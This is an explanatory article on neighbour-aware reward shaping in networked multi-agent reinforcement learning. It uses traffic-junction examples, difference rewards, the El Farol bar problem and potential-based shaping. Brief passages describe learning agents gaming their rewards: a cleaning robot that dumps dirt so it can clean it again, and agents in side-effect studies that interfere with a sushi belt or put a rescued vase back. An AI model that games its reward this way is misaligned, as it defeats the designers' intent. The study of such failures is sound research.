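# Neighbour-aware reward shaping in networked multi-agent reinforcement learning

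## Agents on a network and the costs they impose on each other

Neighbour-aware reward shaping is a family of reinforcement learning methods for training several programs connected in a network, such as the controllers of traffic signals, radio cells or warehouse robots. No single standard algorithm goes by the name. Each program learns from a numerical score for its own part of the system, and it can often raise that score by making its neighbours do worse. The methods add a term to the score that falls when the neighbours do worse, so that the program learns to take this harm into account. The idea of charging for harm to third parties comes from economics.

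### What a single agent learns

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a program, called the agent, to make decisions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes a loop between the agent and its environment, which is everything its decisions act on. At each step the agent observes a state (for a traffic signal, the number of cars waiting in each lane), picks an action (which lights to turn green) and receives a reward, a number for how well the step went. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. When several agents share a system, the local reward of agent i, written r_i, is the reward it gets from its own part of the system, before anything is added.

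An action can pay off or do damage several steps later, so the agent maximises a sum over time. Most methods multiply a reward by a temporal discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, for every step it lies in the future. The discounted return from time t is then

R(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020) defines the other standard quantities in terms of the return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage of a, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better a is than what the policy does on average in that state.

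An agent has to estimate these values as it goes. After each step it can check the old estimate against what has happened since:

δ = r(t) + γ V(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

This δ is the temporal-difference error. Suppose a signal's value estimate is −10 for the current state and −5 for the next, and the step brings a reward of −3. With γ = 0.9, the error is −3 − 4.5 + 10 = 2.5. The step went 2.5 better than the estimate predicted, so the learning rule raises the estimate by some fraction of 2.5. If the value estimates are exact, the average error after an action equals the action's advantage, so many algorithms use the error as an estimate of the advantage.

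### Agents on a graph

Networked multi-agent reinforcement learning places n agents on a graph whose links join agents that affect each other directly. Agents one link apart are neighbours. The setting predates deep learning. *Distributed Value Functions* (Schneider, Wong and colleagues, 1999) describes nodes that sense, act and collect reward locally, while the designer wants to maximise the total reward over all nodes and all time. The intended applications were power grids, network switches and traffic.

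Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, give a precise version. Agent i's next local state depends on its own action and on the present states of itself and its neighbours, and on nothing else:

P(next joint state) = product over all i of P(s_i(t+1) | states of i and its neighbours at t, a_i(t))

The model can also include neighbours' actions with only a change of notation. In the traffic example, each agent is a stretch of road, its state counts the cars waiting for each turn, and its local reward is minus the length of the queue. Cars that leave one stretch on green join the queue on the next. In the wireless example, two users are neighbours if they share an access point, and if both send to it at once, neither packet gets through.

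Large systems are tractable only because of their local structure. Twenty junctions with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ joint states, far too many for any table of values, and *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) identifies this exponential growth as a central difficulty of the field. Distant agents can still affect each other after a delay. An effect can move one link per step, so an action cannot affect an agent two links away at the next step but may affect it considerably at the one after. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, define the "first meeting time" as the earliest step at which one agent's action can reach another.

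Communication usually follows the links too. Chu and colleagues let each agent see only its own state and messages from its neighbours, on the grounds that collecting observations from a whole city adds delay and points of failure. They allow global information during training, which happens offline. An agent uses its reward only while it learns, so if training is offline, a neighbour term in the reward can use data that the traffic signals will never receive in operation.

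### Three junctions in a line

Traffic flows through three junctions, from A to B to C. Each junction's performance is minus the number of cars queued there, and all figures below are changes relative to the queues that would have formed anyway. If A releases its traffic, it gains 6 at time 0. The release adds 8 cars to B's queue at time 1 and 4 to C's at time 2, and each of these additions clears one step later. B's queue can grow by more than A's shrinks because a column of cars arriving on red also blocks traffic that B would have let through. If A holds its traffic back, it gains 2 and B and C are unaffected.

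| | A, time 0 | B, time 1 | C, time 2 | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A releases | +6 | −8 | −4 | −6 |
| A holds | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

A's local reward is higher if it releases, with a gain of 6 rather than 2. This holds for any γ, because A would receive either gain at time 0. But releasing lowers the combined reward of the three junctions by 6, while holding raises it by 2.

The 12 extra cars at B and C are what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision that causes it. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2024) lists traffic, pollution and overfishing among the classic cases. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines an externality among learning agents as an effect of an agent's action on others that local rewards fail to reflect. It defines social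 welfare as the sum of all agents' local rewards over time, discounted by γ, and measures an externality as the welfare of the best joint action minus the welfare when one agent departs from it. Without discounting, that gives 2 − (−6) = 8 for A. This is less than 12 because it subtracts the 4 that A gains by releasing. It is also the gap between selfish learners and a planner, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches with game theory's "price of anarchy".

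### Why independent learners ignore the queues they cause

An independent learner runs a single-agent algorithm on its own local reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. To raise social welfare, A would have to adjust its policy to improve the total return of A, B and C. Le and Ta point out that learning from local rewards drops every part of that sum except A's own, so A's update would be the same whether B had 8 cars or 800.

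Better information does not stop agents from imposing costs on each other. In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) ran a small grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents start on either side of the middle of a corridor, with one goal in the middle and one at each end. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and each move subtracts 0.01. The middle goal is nearer, but if both agents go for it they collide and only one of them, chosen at random, gets the reward. Both agents could see the whole corridor, yet independent learners still settled on the middle goal and averaged about 0.5 each, where the best possible return was 1. A second algorithm, built to use neighbours' observations, did no better. The agents had the information they needed to avoid colliding, but their rewards gave them no incentive to use it.

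Harm that comes back to the agent that caused it is an exception. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) includes two test games that show the difference. In one, each interaction between two neighbours enters both their rewards equally, so an agent that hurts its neighbour hurts itself as much. In the other, agents stand on a one-way ring, and a high-value action benefits the actor but burdens the agents further along. Only the second game has an externality to correct. Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021) found in *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate when the agents they help can help them in return. Their four agents processed goods along a supply chain, and repairing a broken station took two agents. Agents downstream learned to help repair stations upstream, since otherwise no goods reached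 them, and the upstream agents learned to help in return. When the experimenters swapped in an agent that had never learned to help, its downstream neighbour stopped helping it. Outcomes varied a lot over eight runs, so this kind of cooperation is possible but not reliable.

In the A, B, C line, effects pass in only one direction. On real roads, a long enough queue at B would spill back into A, and A's local reward would then reflect, after a delay, some of the damage.

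### Why one shared reward is a poor cure

One remedy is to train every agent on the global reward, the sum of all the local rewards. (Some papers use the average, which doesn't change which policy is best.) A would then compare −6 with +2 and learn to hold. This works well for three junctions.

An agent's effect on the total score becomes harder to detect as the network grows. Suppose A is one of 100 junctions, and each junction's score varies by about 5 cars (one standard deviation), independently of A's choice and of the other junctions. The total then varies by about 50, while A's choice changes it by 8. To detect that difference at two standard errors, A would have to try each action roughly 310 times. If A used only the sum for A, B and C, it would need about 9 tries of each. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) describes this problem as a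 signal-to-noise ratio that falls with team size. Working out which agent's action earned which part of a joint result is usually called the credit assignment problem.

Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved in 2005 that no cleverness in the algorithm gets around it. In their construction each of n agents has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and a coin flip decides which is which. The learner sees only the average reward, which can take just n + 1 different values. After m trials there are at most (n + 1)^m possible records, and so at most that many policies the learner could end up with. The chance that any one of them is close to perfect shrinks exponentially with n. For a good policy to be among the candidates, the number of trials has to satisfy

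m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

Bagnell and Ng illustrate this with 100,000 traffic lights, which they say would need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. That figure leaves out the logarithm; including it brings the guaranteed minimum closer to 2,800 days, or more than seven years. If each agent can read its own reward, two trials are enough to solve the same problem for any n. In more general networks, they show that a number of trials proportional to log n is enough, assuming that the neighbour structure is known, neighbourhoods stay small and the agents explore well. The learner in that proof uses the local rewards as data but still maximises the global total, so the theorem supports keeping rewards separate while learning but does not support selfish objectives.

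A shared reward also produces what are known as lazy agents. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how one agent learns a good policy and a second holds back to avoid disturbing it.

In experiments, agents do badly when trained on only a global reward or only a local one. Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, trained routers to keep down the load on a network's busiest link. On three networks of increasing complexity, training converged in 30, 30 and 10 percent of runs with the global reward, and in 50, 40 and 30 percent with a local reward based on each router's own links. With the sum of the two rewards, it converged in 60, 50 and 50 percent. Each setting had only ten runs, so a 10-point gap is a single run, and Mao and colleagues call the work preliminary. In most of the runs where the local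 reward failed, the badly balanced links were just beyond those that the nearest router's reward measured, so the imbalance was an externality.

Le and Ta tested a compromise between local and global rewards, in which each agent learns only from the rewards of agents it can affect, counted from the first step at which it can affect them. In a foraging game, independent learners scored 0.66 with local rewards, 0.68 with the global reward and 0.89 with this filter. The filter did not help in a simplified combat game, where the agents had to learn who affects whom. Chu and colleagues make a similar but more gradual compromise with a spatial discount factor, which gives other agents' rewards less weight the further away they are.

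### Two reasons to change a reward

Reward shaping means giving a learner rewards on top of those the environment supplies. Researchers do this for two quite different reasons and do not always distinguish between them.

One reason to shape rewards is to speed up learning. If a reward arrives only at the end of a long task, extra rewards along the way help the agent find a good policy sooner. They should not change which policy is best, but they can. Mao and colleagues retell a textbook case in which a robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. The standard safeguard is potential-based shaping, which gives each state a score and adds to the reward γ times the next state's score minus the current state's score.

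The other reason is to change what the agent learns, and this is the purpose of neighbour terms. Releasing traffic is A's best policy under its local reward, so faster learning would only bring the three junctions to −6 sooner. The shaped reward, meaning the local reward plus the neighbour term, has to make a different policy best. If the term subtracted 1 for each of the 12 cars, releasing would score 6 − 12 = −6 and holding would still score 2, so A would rank the two actions in the same order as the junctions' total reward does. Hua and colleagues do the same in the prisoner's dilemma, with a penalty that makes cooperation each player's best choice whatever the other does.

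Yi and colleagues criticise several shaping methods for altering the original objective. A neighbour term is meant to alter agent A's own objective, so the criticism holds when the new rewards also lead the group away from maximising social welfare, which a plain penalty does not rule out. In the method Yi and colleagues propose, each agent divides its reward among itself and its neighbours in shares that add up to one, so the total reward over all agents does not change.

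A neighbour term resembles a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm done. Ng and colleagues note that such a tax requires an authority that can estimate the harm fairly accurately and make the agents pay for it. In Hua and colleagues' work, this authority is a central planner that observes the global state and every agent's action. Controllers that exchange messages only with their neighbours have no such planner, so they must determine the charge another way.

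## What a neighbour's performance is compared with

A controller without a central planner has to work out for itself whether a neighbour has done worse. It needs a measure, which is the number that stands for the neighbour's performance, and a reference point, which is the number to compare it with. If m_j(t) is neighbour j's performance at time t and b_j(t) is the reference point, the change in performance is

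Δ_j(t) = m_j(t) − b_j(t)

A negative change counts as a loss. The same column of cars from A can appear at B as a loss of 8, no change, or a loss followed by an equal gain, depending on the reference point.

### Reward, queue or long-run value

The simplest measure is the neighbour's immediate reward, which the neighbour already receives and can pass on at every step. This reward reflects harm only once the harm reaches the neighbour, so while A's cars are still on the road to B, B's reward looks normal.

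An agent can sometimes measure a physical quantity, such as a neighbour's queue length or signal quality, with its own sensors, so the neighbour need not report anything. But the quantity may not track what the neighbour is trying to achieve. If B keeps its main road on red to clear a longer queue in a side street, the main-road queue grows while B's total performance improves. Similarly, a radio cell's signal quality can drop while its users have nothing to send.

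Estimated long-run value falls as soon as the harm is foreseeable. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 8 cars one step ahead lowers an accurate estimate of B's value by 7.2. This requires the estimate to be well trained and B's state to include the approaching cars.

The choice also determines what the agent must know about others. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) defines both kinds of reward for an agent that takes others into account. When everyone acts at once, the agent receives a weighted share of the others' immediate rewards, so it needs their reward functions, or at least a probability distribution over them. When the others act only after the agent has finished, it receives a weighted share of the return they can expect from the state it leaves behind, so it needs their value functions. In both cases the others follow fixed policies, but agents on a network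 usually all learn at the same time, so any such knowledge goes out of date during training.

### Comparing the neighbour with its own record

The cheapest reference point is the neighbour's performance one step earlier:

Δ_j(t) = m_j(t) − m_j(t−1)

B has to store only one number and send one number to A, but the difference includes everything that happened in that step. Suppose rush hour alone would lengthen B's queue by 5 cars between time 0 and time 1. The change at B is then −13 if A releases its traffic and −5 if A holds it. Either way, A is penalised for 5 cars it never sent, and it would be penalised in the same way for cars from a third junction. The comparison also rewards A for B's recovery. Without the rush-hour traffic, B's queue is 8 cars shorter when it clears at time 2, so A receives +8 for the end of a jam it caused. How much this gain cancels the earlier loss depends on the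 discounting in A's return.

A running average gives a steadier reference point:

b_j(t) = (1/t) × (m_j(0) + m_j(1) + … + m_j(t−1))

The neighbour stores the average and a count of steps. After 100 quiet steps, A's release changes B's performance by −8 when the cars arrive and by only about +0.08 when they clear, so the false gain almost disappears. But this method penalises A more for long disturbances. If rush hour adds 5 cars to B's queue for 60 steps, the one-step comparison penalises A for 5 cars once. The running average penalises A at every step, for 5 cars at the first and still for about 3 at the sixtieth. An average does reduce the effect of single noisy outcomes, which is why *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) has each neighbour compare its average reward, not its latest one, with the reward the agent reports.

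The neighbour's own value estimate, V_j(s(t)), can also be the reference point. The change Δ_j(t) is then the neighbour's temporal-difference error. Only the neighbour can compute this error, but it can send the result as a single number. The comparison accounts for rush hour if the neighbour has learned to expect it, for example because its state includes the time of day. A crash, or an unusual action by a third agent, still counts against A.

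Harm that A causes regularly also becomes part of B's value estimate. Suppose this estimate is accurate and B observes the approaching cars. If A releases half the time, B's value before A acts is −3.6, so a release produces an error of −7.2 + 3.6 = −3.6 and holding produces +3.6. If A always releases, B's value before A acts is −7.2, so another release produces an error of zero and holding would produce +7.2. The gap between the two actions is 7.2 in both cases, so A can still learn which is better for B, provided that the neighbour term rewards gains as well as penalising losses.

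In *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) compared the running average with the temporal-difference error in a scheme where agents reward or penalise one another according to whether their own situation has improved. They ran each version 20 times. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the running-average version settled on mutual defection, which has the worst joint payoff in the game, while the temporal-difference version was among the most efficient of the methods tested. In a game where players collect coins and hurt others by taking coins of the wrong colour, the running-average agents took coins of their own colour about as often as random players did.

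Phan and colleagues attribute the coin result to short-sightedness, because an average of past rewards contains no information about what the present state will lead to. That explanation fits the prisoner's dilemma less well, because its payoffs arrive immediately. The temporal-difference error does better in the experiments, but the reason is not fully clear from them.

### Comparing the neighbour with what would have happened

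All three of these reference points mix A's effect with everyone else's. To isolate it, the agent can compare the neighbour's performance with what it would have been if the agent had taken a default action c_i and everything else had stayed the same:

Δ_j(t) = m_j(t) − m_j(t, if agent i had taken c_i)

Let holding traffic back be A's default. If A releases, the changes at B and C are as follows.

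| Reference point | Junction | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step earlier | B | −8 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| One step earlier | C | 0 | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| A holds back | B | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| A holds back | C | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The losses measured against the default add up to the 12 extra cars. Rush hour cancels out because it lengthens the queue in both the real case and the hypothetical one. This accuracy requires a model that simulates what B's queue would have been or learns to predict it from A's action, because that queue can't be observed.

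A third agent's action cancels out too, unless its effect combines with A's. Suppose junction D also feeds B. B can absorb a column of cars from either A or D, but the two columns together add 8 cars to its queue. If A and D both release their columns, removing either one would prevent the jam, so each agent is penalised for 8 cars and the penalties add up to twice the harm. If instead either column alone would cause the full jam, removing one changes nothing, so neither agent is penalised.

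The fifth reference point allows for the neighbour's response. After A acts, B can still choose its own action a_j, and the best it can then achieve is the maximum over a_j of Q_j(s, a_i, a_j). Subtracting this from what B actually achieves would measure B's own mistakes and miss the harm from A. The useful comparison is between the best B can still get and the best it could have got under A's default:

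Δ_j = max over a_j of Q_j(s, a_i, a_j) − max over a_j of Q_j(s, c_i, a_j)

*Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2024) uses a counterfactual of this kind for robots that must avoid blocking one another. The agent needs an estimate of the neighbour's Q-values for every pair of actions, but it is not penalised for the neighbour's mistakes. The penalty may be too small if the neighbour is still learning. If a well-timed green light at B could cut the loss from 8 cars to 3, A is penalised for only 3, even while B has not yet learned that timing and the actual loss is still 8.

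### Difference rewards and the crowded bar

The comparison with a default comes from research on "collective intelligence" at NASA in the 1990s. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked what reward each agent should receive so that selfish learning would raise G, a score for the whole system. They wanted rewards to be factored and learnable. A reward is factored if, with the other agents' choices fixed, any action that raises the agent's own reward also raises G. It is learnable to the extent that it depends on the agent's own action more than on everyone else's. If every agent receives G as its reward, that reward is factored, but in a large system it is hard to learn from.

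Their alternative, the "wonderful life utility", takes its name from the Frank Capra film:

WLU_i(z) = G(z) − G(z with everything that agent i affects clamped to a fixed value)

Here z is the full history of the system. Rewards of this type later became known as difference rewards. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form, G(z) − D(z₋ᵢ), where D can be any function of the other agents' moves. Agent i cannot change D, so subtracting it doesn't change how i ranks its own actions, and a well-chosen D removes much of the noise.

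The rush-hour error adds noise to A's reward but does not bias its choice of action, as long as gains count as fully as losses and A cannot influence the reference point. With the one-step comparison, the change at B was −13 or −5 during rush hour and −8 or 0 otherwise, so the gap between A's two actions is 8 with or without the 5 extra cars. The noise does become bias if A mostly releases at rush hour and its state does not include the time of day. A's past actions also affect B's previous performance, running average and value estimate, so using any of these as the reference point no longer guarantees an unbiased choice over several steps.

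Clamping requires no simulation. Wolpert and Tumer replace the affected parts of the recorded history with fixed values and compute G again, even if the resulting history could never occur. In the three-junction example, the affected parts are A's queue at time 0, B's at time 1 and C's at time 2. Clamping all three to their usual lengths makes the subtracted term 0, so releasing scores −6 and holding scores +2. A simulation with holding as the default gives −8 for releasing and 0 for holding. With either method, holding scores 8 more than releasing. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a variant, the "aristocrat utility", which compares the agent's action with its average action. If A's two actions have equal weight, the average total is −2, so releasing scores −4 and holding scores +4.

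The method can fail if the list of affected parts is too short. If the designer clamps only A's own queue, the subtracted term still contains the losses of 8 and 4 at B and C. Releasing then scores −6 − (−12) = +6 and holding scores +2, which are A's local rewards again. A list that is too long usually adds noise, but it is safer, since Wolpert and Tumer prove that the reward stays factored if the clamped set contains everything the agent affects.

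They tested the idea on a version of the El Farol bar problem in which 168 agents each choose one of seven nights a week to go to a bar. A night with y visitors is worth α·y·exp(−y/6), where α is the night's weight (unrelated to spatial discounting). This value peaks at six visitors, or 42 over the week, so there are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold. Agents learned from one of three rewards: an equal share of their night's value, the total value of the week, or the wonderful-life reward, which is the night's value minus what it would have been without the agent.

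With equal shares, results were poor and got worse as the agents learned, because everyone had a reason to come even when another visitor lowered the night's value. For example, when only one night counts and α = 7, a seventh visitor lowers the night's value by about 0.19 but receives a share of about 2.18, whereas staying away earns nothing. The wonderful-life reward gives that visitor −0.19 instead.

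Agents eventually reached the optimum with both the global reward and the wonderful-life reward, but the global reward was much slower. When only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the wonderful-life reward. When all seven nights counted, it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. An agent needed only the attendance on its own night to compute its wonderful-life reward. These times are averages over 50 runs with a very simple learning rule, in a setting where agents affect one another only through crowding.

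In a second experiment, each "leader" had two followers who always attended on the leader's night, whatever they had chosen themselves. Wolpert and Tumer picked payoffs that would mislead any leader whose clamped set left out its followers. Such a leader compared the real week with an impossible one in which it changed nights but its followers did not, and the system drifted to the worst possible score. With random sets, performance also deteriorated until week 500, when a separate procedure rebuilt each set from the agents whose attendance correlated most with the leader's. The system then quickly reached the optimum. This procedure would be less reliable on roads, because rush hour makes queues grow at the same time at junctions that don't affect one another.

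Wolpert and Tumer prove that under a perfectly factored reward, G is at a local maximum when no agent can gain by changing its action alone. This maximum may not be the best outcome overall. For example, if either column of cars would jam B by itself, neither A nor D gains by holding back alone, because B stays jammed unless both do.

### What counts as doing nothing

Research on side effects has examined the choice of default most closely. It usually concerns a single agent that should finish its task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward:

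r(s_t, a_t) − β d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state falls short of it (for example, how many other states have become harder to reach) and β is a weight. The experiments compared three baselines in small grid worlds, with scores averaged over 20 runs and scaled so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is held responsible for every change. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it, and the agent only has to walk to a goal. Under two of the three penalties tested, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop it being eaten, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. It scored 0 in those two cases, compared with 0.8 with no penalty. Junction A has a similar reason to hold back traffic all morning if it is penalised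 for any growth in B's queue since dawn. Some holding back is useful on a network, because sparing B during its rush hour can raise social welfare, but it becomes harmful when the penalty outweighs A's loss from the delay.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also use the starting state s₀ in one version of their reward. They cap the others' value at V(s₀) by using min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s′ is now the state the agent leaves behind. The agent therefore loses reward if others end up worse off than at the start, but gains nothing if they end up better off. The paper notes that an agent could still do damage and then just enough good to make up for it.

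The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The sushi gets eaten in that world too, so the agent leaves it alone. But in another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt before it breaks. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several of the penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. A neighbour term that penalises only losses would not punish the rescue, but after sparing B 8 cars compared with inaction, A could later send it 8 more without penalty.

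The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its last step only. Each action is compared with it once, so the agent has no incentive to offset the action's effects later. However, this comparison misses delayed harm. When A releases, the comparison at time 1 includes B's 8 extra cars, but by time 2 the cars heading for C are already part of the baseline, so C's loss of 4 is not counted. This can be fixed by simulating both the actual and baseline worlds forward from time 1, with the agent doing nothing in either, and comparing the whole futures. With that addition, the stepwise baseline avoided both interference and offsetting in tests by Krakovna and colleagues, but they computed the inaction baselines with a perfect simulator, which a traffic signal would not have.

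Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), by much of the same team, identified a gap in the remedy. In its example, an agent must open a door to leave a house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulated future assigns the penalty when the agent opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce its penalty. The paper therefore recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode. That baseline can again encourage offsetting, which includes closing the door, because the agent undoes its own effect on the world. The baseline alone cannot distinguish this from putting the rescued vase back on the belt. A neighbour term that also rewarded improvements would reward closing the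 door even under the stepwise baseline.

All the inaction baselines depend on how "doing nothing" is defined. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest "following the road" as a better default, but say that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general. The same problem arises with traffic signals. If doing nothing means leaving the lights as they are, and A's lights are already green towards B, then releasing traffic is the default and A receives no penalty for the queue it causes. A fixed timetable of greens would avoid this, but the penalty would then depend on how well the timetable was chosen.

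## How the change enters the reward, and when it deters harm

A measure and a reference point give the change in a neighbour's performance, Δ_j, but this number still has to enter the agent's reward. The general form is

r̃_i(t) = r_i(t) + Σ_j w_ij × Δ_j(t)

where r̃_i is agent i's shaped reward and w_ij is the weight on agent j's change. The sum runs over every agent the designer chooses to include. In the three-junction example it includes B and C, although C is two links from A. A weight of 1 makes a car in B's queue cost A as much as a car in its own.

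As written, the term is two-sided, so A loses reward when a neighbour does worse and gains reward when the neighbour does better. A penalty-only term replaces Δ_j with min(Δ_j, 0), which drops the gains. A bonus-only term replaces it with max(Δ_j, 0), which drops the losses.

If the reference point is the neighbour's performance one step earlier, a two-sided term, which counts both losses and gains, penalises A for causing a jam but also credits A when the jam ends. How much of the penalty remains after that credit depends on how the term treats discounting.

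### Potential-based terms deter nothing

Suppose the neighbour term is γ times the neighbour's next performance minus its present performance:

F_j(t) = γ m_j(t+1) − m_j(t)

This is potential-based shaping, with the neighbour's performance as the score. The change between t and t+1 belongs to the reward for step t, because the action at t led to it. Agent i maximises a discounted sum of rewards, so the discounted sum of F_j decides whether the term deters anything. With the subscript left out, the sum begins

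[γ m(1) − m(0)] + γ [γ m(2) − m(1)] + γ² [γ m(3) − m(2)] + …

The first bracket adds γ m(1) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ² m(2) and the third subtracts it. Over T steps everything cancels except the two ends:

sum of γ^t F_j(t) = γ^T m_j(T) − m_j(0)

Agent i cannot change m_j(0), the neighbour's performance before agent i acts. As T goes to infinity, the term for the neighbour's final performance shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the score stays within bounds (*Calculus on MDPs*, 2022). Under these conditions, the neighbour term adds the same constant to the return of every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best. This follows from the definition and holds for any weight and any amount of harm.

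This holds for the three junctions with γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1. If A releases, the term for B is −7.2 at time 0 and +8 at time 1, which discounting reduces to +7.2. The term for C is −3.6 at time 1 and +4 at time 2, which discounting reduces to −3.24 and +3.24. The total is 0, so releasing is still worth 6 and holding 2.

On a single step, the shaping term can look like a reward to A for keeping B jammed. If B's jam lasted ten steps, the term would be 0.9 × (−8) + 8 = +0.8 for every step on which the queue stayed at its full length. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps can carry positive shaping rewards even though the discounted sum is the same for every policy. Here, after discounting, the small rewards and the final recovery add up to exactly the 7.2 that A lost at the start.

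*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved the result for a single agent. It also proved a converse, that any other kind of reward for moving between states can change the best policy in some environment. Because potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it is safe for speeding up learning but cannot deter harm when the best policy is a harmful one.

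With several agents, the usual solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive it. Their proof holds the other agents' policies fixed and applies the cancellation above. The shaping shifts the expected return of each of agent i's policies by the same constant, so a policy that was a best reply to the others remains one.

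Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, added the converse for several agents. They built a three-state game in which one player can reach the last state directly or by a detour. If the added reward departs from the potential-based form by a positive amount d, they set the original reward for the direct route to d/2. The player then prefers the direct route by d/2 without the added reward, and the detour by d/2 with it. The preference reverses because the direct route's original advantage is smaller than d. A neighbour term that departs only slightly from the potential-based form will therefore deter an agent from harm only when the agent gains little from it.

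### Where the cancellation fails

The cancellation requires that agent i's action cannot affect m_j(0). B's queue length meets this condition because A's action at time 0 cannot change it until time 1, but a neighbour's reward may not. For example, two radio users, A and B, might share an access point and each receive a reward of 1 for every packet they deliver. If A sends at time 0, B's packet is lost and m_B(0) is 0 instead of 1. The neighbour term sums to −m_B(0), which is 0 if A sends and −1 if A waits, so it gives A an incentive to cause the collision. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains that a score that depends on the action can change the order of an agent's preferences. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the standard correction, in which the agent adds the score back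 when it chooses an action. This removes the perverse incentive, but the term again has no deterrent effect.

Stopping a training run early also leaves part of the sum uncancelled. If the run ends at time 1, B's queue is still 8 cars longer and the leftover is 0.9 × (−8) = −7.2. Releasing is then worth −1.2, so A learns to hold. If the run ends at time 2, only C's leftover of −3.24 remains, so releasing is worth 2.76 and A learns to release. Lu and colleagues avoid this by requiring a score of zero in every final state.

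A score that changes during training does not bring the deterrent back. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses scores of this kind, which estimate each agent's contribution to a team, and relies on a later proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the equilibria still stay the same. A potential-based term built on a neighbour's value estimate therefore fails even while the neighbour is still learning. (The neighbour's temporal-difference error behaves differently, because it also contains the neighbour's reward.)

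### The plain difference charges for a sliver of the harm

A designer could easily leave out the γ and use m_j(t+1) − m_j(t). This plain difference splits into the potential-based term and a remainder:

m_j(t+1) − m_j(t) = [γ m_j(t+1) − m_j(t)] + (1 − γ) m_j(t+1)

In a long run the bracket sums to −m_j(0), as before. The discounted sum of the plain difference is therefore

−m_j(0) + (1 − γ) × [m_j(1) + γ m_j(2) + γ² m_j(3) + …]

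The last bracket is the neighbour's discounted performance from the next step onwards. The harm still counts, but only at a fraction 1 − γ of its size, which is 10% at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99. This is because A gets the penalty back one step later, discounted by γ.

For the three junctions at γ = 0.9, the term for B sums to −8 + 7.2 = −0.8 and the term for C sums to −3.6 + 3.24 = −0.36. Releasing is therefore worth 6 − 1.16 = 4.84 to A, which is still more than the 2 it gets from not releasing. A's private advantage from releasing is 4, so the weight on the two terms would have to exceed about 3.4 to change A's choice.

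A weight of 1/(1 − γ) would restore the full penalty. At γ = 0.99 the weight is 100, so an 8-car jam at B would lower A's reward by 800 at one step and raise it by 800 at the next. After discounting, the net penalty is 8. An agent that learns from noisy samples would need a great many of them to detect so small a difference between two large rewards.

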